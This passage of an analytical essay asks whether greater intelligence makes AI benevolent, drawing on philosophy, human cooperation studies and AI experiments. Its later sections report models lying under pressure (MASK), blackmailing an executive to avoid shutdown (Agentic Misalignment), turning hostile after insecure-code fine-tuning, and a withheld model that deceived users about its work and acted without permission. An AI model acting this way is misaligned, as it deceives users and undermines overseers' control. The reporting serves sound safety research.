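Like Moravec, successionists do not need to infer benevolence from intelligence, but they do need to know that the successor would be worthy. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* gives conditions for accepting one, including that the machines be conscious and be distinct individuals. A paperclip maximizer could meet Faggella's requirements for capability and survival without being conscious, in which case it would carry on nothing of value. A reader commenting on *The memetics of AI successionism* raised a related worry: "The AI you want isn't the AI you'll get".

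### Loyalty to humans

Vox's reporter replies to the successionists that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". That gives people a good reason to want to survive. But if digital minds existed, they would be valuable to themselves too, and there might be a thousand times as many of them.

Bernard Williams, whom D'Alessandro discusses, imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that their part of the universe will never improve until they remove humanity. If morality consists only of universal principles, and the aliens understand these better than people do, people would seem to have no moral grounds to object. Williams thought people would still be right to resist, out of something like loyalty to humanity. Bostrom had made a similar argument to Yudkowsky in 1998, saying that morality could not require people to engineer their own martyrdom.

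Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, offers a mathematical theory of partial concern. An agent should try to maximize

*S* = Σ *c*(*i*) × *w*(*i*)

where *w*(*i*) is the wellbeing of a being *i*, and *c*(*i*) is its connectedness to the agent, a number between 0 and 1. Connectedness measures how much of the agent's identity that being carries, such as memories, relationships and character. An egoist gives only themselves a *c* of 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian gives every conscious being 1. Hendrycks proposes something in between, in which beings that carry the same part of the agent's identity share the credit for it.

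This rule changes the replacement example. If a thousand identical digital minds each carry the same tenth of your identity, each has a connectedness of 0.0001, and together they have 0.1, the same as one of them would have alone. Even if the minds were all different, everyone's connectedness to you could add up to no more than 1, so numbers alone could never outweigh the people you care about.

But a superintelligence would measure how connected others are to itself, and it might have more in common with other machines than with people. Hendrycks's answer is to give AI systems long, distinctive histories with particular people, so that a system that lost those people would lose part of itself. This might protect those people better than it protects strangers.

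People's partiality to humanity may justify them in resisting a machine that would replace it, without giving the machine a reason to spare them. A father on a sinking ship may be right to save his daughter before five strangers, while a lifeguard who knows none of them may be right to save the five. Similarly, people could be right to favour humanity and an impartial machine could be right to replace it. To avoid that conflict, people would have to build a machine that shared their partiality.

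### Keeping options open

People are also unsure which moral theory is true, and extinction is permanent. D'Alessandro therefore argues that people should put safety before moral perfection, at least until they know much more. If preserving humanity turns out to be a mistake, they can correct it later.

Suppose humanity's future is worth 1 and replacing people would be worth 1,000 if it were right. If it were wrong, it would produce nothing of value and humanity's future would be lost. Waiting a thousand years to find out would use up only a ten-millionth of the ten billion years for which the successors might last, and so would forfeit about 0.0001. Let *p* be the probability that replacement is right. Acting now is better than waiting only if

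*p* × 0.0001 > (1 − *p*) × 1

which means that *p* must be greater than about 99.99 percent. These numbers are invented, and people might learn nothing by waiting. But a small chance of being wrong can justify a long delay when the future is long enough.

To be that confident, people would need more than a machine's assurance that it knew the truth. They would have to trust the moral principles they had tried to give it, the method used to instil them, and its ability to apply them. D'Alessandro concludes that if a supposedly moral AI threatened to end humanity, people would have at least as much reason to doubt the AI as to doubt their own judgement.

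In a 2021 paper that D'Alessandro quotes, Shulman and Bostrom suggest preserving humanity partly "to hedge against moral error", and a superintelligence that doubted its own moral views could accept that reason. But one that had discovered the true morality would have no error to hedge against, so it would have no moral reason to wait if that morality favoured replacing people.

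## Evidence from people and AI systems on intelligence and good conduct

Even if a cruel superintelligence is possible, people might never build one. Intelligence and good conduct might go together often enough in practice that smarter machines usually turn out kinder. The orthogonality thesis cannot refute this, because it is only about which minds are possible. Settling the question requires evidence from minds that already exist, including animals, people and recent AI systems.

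### Goertzel's mind children

In his October 2025 essay *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel grants that "in theory" someone could pair an arbitrarily intelligent mind with arbitrarily stupid values. He thinks this is unlikely in practice because certain kinds of minds naturally develop certain kinds of values. He was replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

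Goertzel agrees that a mind chosen at random from all possible minds probably wouldn't care about people, but he rejects this as an argument about AI because nobody will choose a mind that way. He says builders will start their machines off with some version of human values and the purpose of serving "at least some humans". Like Moravec, he calls these machines "mind children", and he thinks raising them well matters more than trying to stop people from building them.

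Goertzel is right that we can infer little about the minds people will build from the number of possible minds. But "at least some humans" could mean only an army or a dictator, and the machine that serves them could be terrible for everyone else.

Language models are the clearest example of machines that inherit something from human culture. A model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing. To do this well, it has to represent how a kind person would answer a question and how a swindler would. Developers then train it to answer as a helpful and honest assistant. Both ways of answering come from human culture, and the later training largely determines which one the model uses.

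Goertzel thinks these language models already show that intelligence and values are not orthogonal, and he is encouraged that developers can influence the models' behaviour through training. But if training can push a model's values in one direction, it can probably push them in another, which is roughly what someone who accepted the orthogonality thesis would expect. Goertzel doubts that language models will reach human-level intelligence, and his team is designing a different system for self-reflection and "moral agency". He says this makes a good outcome more likely but does not guarantee it, so much of his optimism depends on the design.

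He also points out that mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles or earthworms and tend to be warmer and more compassionate. He argues that humans have broader compassion than most other mammals because their intelligence lets them empathise with creatures unlike themselves.

Mammals may instead have evolved warmth because they feed their young with milk. A mother that felt nothing for her young would leave few descendants, however clever she was. Octopuses, whose ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, can solve puzzles and open jars, but most live alone and some eat one another. Chimpanzees are among the most intelligent mammals, and groups of males sometimes kill their neighbours. Intelligence may widen the sympathy an animal already has, as Goertzel suggests, but these cases give little reason to think that intelligence creates sympathy.

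### Cooperation in the laboratory

Economists have studied intelligence and cooperation in people by having them play the repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, compared thirty-six such experiments run at colleges and universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for each additional 100 points in their school's average score on the SAT, an American college admission test. The result held up under several statistical checks, but Jones compared whole schools, whose students may have differed in many ways besides intelligence.

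Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave university students a reasoning test and, two days later, had them play a repeated game in groups of people with similar scores. Nobody told the students how the groups had been chosen. In each round, each player earned 48 units if both cooperated and 25 if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, that player earned 50 and the other earned 12. After each round, the same pair had a 75 percent chance of playing another, so an average match lasted four rounds. In total, 792 students took part in this and the related experiments.

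The two groups cooperated about equally often at first. As they played more matches, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 percent in the high-scoring group and stayed at about 40 percent in the low-scoring group. Proto and colleagues traced much of the difference to the low-scoring group's greater tendency to betray a partner straight after both had cooperated. This mistake gained a student two units but often lost them far more later. In a different game, where betraying a cooperative partner brought no gain even in the short run, the two groups cooperated about equally.

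This is strong evidence that intelligence helps people cooperate when cooperation benefits them, but much weaker evidence that intelligent people care more about their partners. When the researchers lowered the chance of another round to 50 percent, which made the average match two rounds long, cooperation was low in both groups in all but one unusual session. They concluded that more intelligent people "are not unconditional cooperators". They also asked some players whether they had cooperated because it felt right or made them feel nice, and found no significant difference between the groups.

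A single-round experiment tests concern for others better than a repeated one because players don't face the threat of later punishment. Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013) found that more intelligent people defected more in such an experiment (*Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game*). They had predicted this because they thought intelligent people would more readily understand that their choice was anonymous and had no later consequences.

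Other laboratory studies have conflicting results. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2023) lists nine that used simple games of giving and cooperation. More intelligent people were less generous in four of them and more generous in three, and the other two found no relationship. Some of these studies used the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to share with another who can do nothing about it. If intelligence reliably made people kinder, the effect should be clearest in a game like this.

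A superintelligence would also know that it was cleverer than the people it dealt with. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, told players how they and their partners had scored on a test of cognitive ability. In the prisoner's dilemma, the more intelligent players cooperated less when they learned that their partner was less able. They may have expected a less able partner to make mistakes, or seen a chance to exploit them. Neither explanation is reassuring about a superintelligence, because people would be its less able partners.

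### Giving, voting and crime

Outside laboratories, people often have a chance to be kind without gaining anything by it. Elinder and Erixson studied 1.2 million Swedish men who had taken an intelligence test, mostly at 18 or 19, when they enlisted for military service between 1969 and 1997. Enlistment was compulsory, so the records cover more than 90 percent of the men born in each year. The researchers checked whether the men, by then mostly in their forties and fifties, gave to charity, voted in the 2009 election to the European Parliament and owned an environmentally friendly car.

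More intelligent men were more likely to do all three. The researchers also compared 5,890 pairs of twins, to remove much of the influence of upbringing and some of the influence of genes. The table shows how much more likely each behaviour was for a man who scored one standard deviation (about 15 IQ points) higher.

| Behaviour | All men | Within pairs of twins |
|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 41% | 26% |
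| Voting | 30% | 11% |
| Owning an eco-friendly car | 14% | 13% |

The published version of the study has almost the same figures for all men, according to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025). Overall turnout in the election was only 45.5 percent. A 30 percent increase from there would bring turnout to about 59 percent, but an 11 percent increase would bring it to just over 50 percent.

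These are the best data on the subject, and they support the view that intelligence and kindness go together. The twin comparison does not settle what causes what, since twins can differ in schooling, friends and health as well as in intelligence, and most non-identical twins share only about half of the genes that vary between people. The behaviours are also fairly weak signs of kindness. A man can vote for his own financial interests, or buy an electric car because he likes it, and Elinder and Erixson say that none of the three behaviours is entirely unselfish. But among the about 600 men for whom they had survey answers, the more intelligent ones described themselves as more altruistic.

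The evidence from personality research is more mixed. The psychologist Kevin Stanek helped to combine thousands of earlier analyses of personality and mental ability. The news site Nordot reported that more compassionate people tended to score higher on tests of ability and more polite people tended to score lower, though both relationships were fairly weak. If the same pattern held for machines, a more intelligent one might be more inclined to help but less inclined to defer.

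Studies of crime seem to support the optimists too. Hutten et al. combined 101 studies with 12,789 participants and found that offenders scored on average 0.44 standard deviations lower than non-offenders on tests of mental functioning. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen offender would still outscore a randomly chosen non-offender about 38 percent of the time. The gap was largest, at 0.56 standard deviations, for social cognition, which includes recognising other people's feelings.

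The gap mostly disappeared when the researchers compared offenders with psychiatric and other clinical patients who had not offended. This suggests that the low scores come from general health problems common among offenders and may have little to do with crime itself. Studies of offenders also tend to miss people who never get caught, and clever embezzlers are more likely to be among them.

The link between intelligence and crime also depends on the kind of crime. Researchers at the University of Valencia combined studies of IQ and violence and found that lower IQ was linked particularly with reactive violence, in which someone lashes out at a provocation, according to PsyPost's *People who engage in impulsive violence tend to have lower IQ scores*. Intelligent people may be better at stopping to think before they hit someone. But poisoning someone already takes forethought, so this ability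 may not prevent it. The harm people fear from a superintelligence is much more like poisoning, because it would be part of a plan.

Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. Some of the studies that Elinder and Erixson review found less deforestation in countries with higher average IQs, but carbon dioxide emissions rose with average IQ up to a point and then fell. Countries with higher scores are usually richer and have better schools, courts and hospitals, any of which could affect how people behave. A country that becomes more educated also becomes more able to do harm, and its conduct can worsen before it improves.

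### From people to machines

A 2012 forum post about Jones's study, *Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation*, objected that the study had no implications for AI or intelligent aliens that lack human motivations, because its sample included only humans. People with long legs usually have long arms, because the same genes and hormones lengthen both, but a carpenter can build a table with long legs and no arms. Similarly, intelligence and kindness may occur together in people because of how human brains develop, and an engineer might produce one without the other.

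The Swedish men, like the people in Hall's history of moral progress, had human feelings for reason to work on. The study suggests that adding more reasoning to those feelings produces somewhat better conduct, but it doesn't show what reasoning does in a mind without them.

The range of intelligence in these studies is also narrow. Everyone with an IQ above 126 got the top score on the Swedish scale, so a good engineer and Einstein would have scored the same. If turnout were 45.5 percent at an IQ of 100 and rose by 30 percent for every 15 IQ points, everyone with an IQ of 145 would vote, and turnout at 160 would be 130 percent, which is impossible. The relationship must weaken somewhere, and the study contains no information about what happens beyond that point.

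Whether the human pattern would extend to machines depends on what causes it. Elinder and Erixson discuss several possible causes. Intelligent people may understand others' needs better, but a machine that understood people's needs might use that knowledge to manipulate them. Intelligent people may also be kind because they foresee that others will return the favour or admire them for it, but this gives a machine a reason to be kind only while it depends on people.

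The most promising explanation is that intelligent people lose less by being kind, because they can more easily regain whatever they give away. This could apply even more strongly to a superintelligence, which might be able to give every human a comfortable life with a tiny fraction of its resources. A superintelligence that cared even slightly about people might therefore be very generous to them, but it would have no reason to be if it did not care at all.

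The forum post's objection is weaker for language models than for aliens, because language models learn from people's writing and so might also learn the human link between intelligence and kindness.

### What models know and what they do

Language models have become very good at answering moral questions, and Thompson cited their high scores on a test of moral reasoning as evidence that superintelligence would be kind. But such a test can measure knowledge of ethics without measuring conduct. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared many models' scores on safety tests with a general measure of their capability and found that scores on many of the tests rose with capability. A more capable model can therefore look safer because it is better at taking tests, even if its developers have done nothing to make it safer.

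The following year, Ren and another group of colleagues measured honesty separately from knowledge in a test called MASK. They asked a model a factual question in a neutral way to find out what it believed. They then put it in a situation where it had a reason to lie, such as working as a publicist for a company with something to hide, and checked whether it contradicted its earlier answer. Larger models were more accurate about the facts but not more honest. Many of the leading models lied often under pressure.

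This is a better test of the benevolence inference than an ethics exam, because a model that lies in it has already shown that it knows the truth.

Another 2025 study, *Agentic Misalignment* by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, tested how sixteen leading models from several companies acted on their own when given control of an email account at a fictional firm. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of trials, GPT-4.1 in 80 percent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then sent the message anyway.

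The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down, so these figures do not show how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Some models may also have suspected that the situation was invented. But the models' written reasoning is hard to reconcile with the idea that recognising an act as wrong is enough to stop a mind from doing it. A strict internalist could deny that these were genuine moral judgements, but, as Dung argued about killing, the act would harm the victim either way.

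### The effect of training

Comparing a weak model with a strong one cannot show the effect of capability alone, because developers usually change the safety training at the same time. Suppose that greater capability alone would raise the share of a model's answers that are deceptive from 4 to 6 percent, and that better safety training then halves this to 3 percent. Someone comparing the two finished models would see deception fall from 4 to 3 percent and might conclude that intelligence had made the model more honest, when it had made the model more deceptive.

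A cleaner experiment holds capability nearly constant and changes only the training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, a capable OpenAI model that normally behaved well, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and does not mention the security flaw. None of the examples was about ethics or how AI should treat people.

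The new model behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. About 20 percent of its answers to eight selected open-ended questions were harmful or hostile, and some recommended that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no such answers. The researchers also trained a version on the same flawed code, but with users who said they wanted it for a computer security class. That version did not turn hostile, so the flawed code was not enough to cause the change. The change seems to have happened because the assistant in the first set of examples was secretly harming the person it was supposed to help.

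This supports Goertzel and Railton in one respect. The model's good and bad traits were connected, so training it in one kind of harm led to many others. If training in one kind of decency spread as widely, developers could make a machine broadly good without anticipating every situation. The connection may come from the human writing the model learned from, in which characters who secretly sabotage their customers are seldom kind in other ways.

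GPT-4o's intelligence did not protect it from the extra training. The training hardly reduced its knowledge, and it could presumably have explained as well as before why hidden flaws harm people. If intelligence tended to make minds good, we would expect a capable model to resist such training, or at least to keep the effects from spreading. Instead, GPT-4o's bad behaviour spread beyond what it had been trained to do. A superintelligence might be harder to corrupt, but nobody has seen such resistance grow reliably with capability.

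### A more capable model that behaved worse

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was more deceptive than its predecessor and was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

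This is one model and one comparison, and the news reports do not include either model's rate of misbehavior. It is still a clear counterexample to the idea that each more capable model will be better behaved than the last. It is also more realistic than a paperclip maximizer, because a leading company built it while trying to make it safe.

The model's strengths and faults may have come from the same training. A developer who rewards a model for finishing long tasks without help may also reward it for not stopping to ask, and for reporting success when it has failed. OpenAI has not confirmed that this happened. If it did, different training might have produced the same ability without the faults.

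The company's decision is also encouraging because developers can test models and refuse to release those that behave badly. OpenAI said it would work on making its future models safer, though it expected them to be even more capable. Such selection could make intelligence and good conduct go together in the machines people use, even if intelligence did not cause the good conduct.

It also makes the public evidence misleading. Suppose a company trains a hundred very capable models, half of which behave badly, and releases only the other half. Anyone who studied the released models would find them all highly intelligent and well behaved. They could easily conclude that intelligence had produced the good behavior, and that the company no longer needed to test for good behavior.
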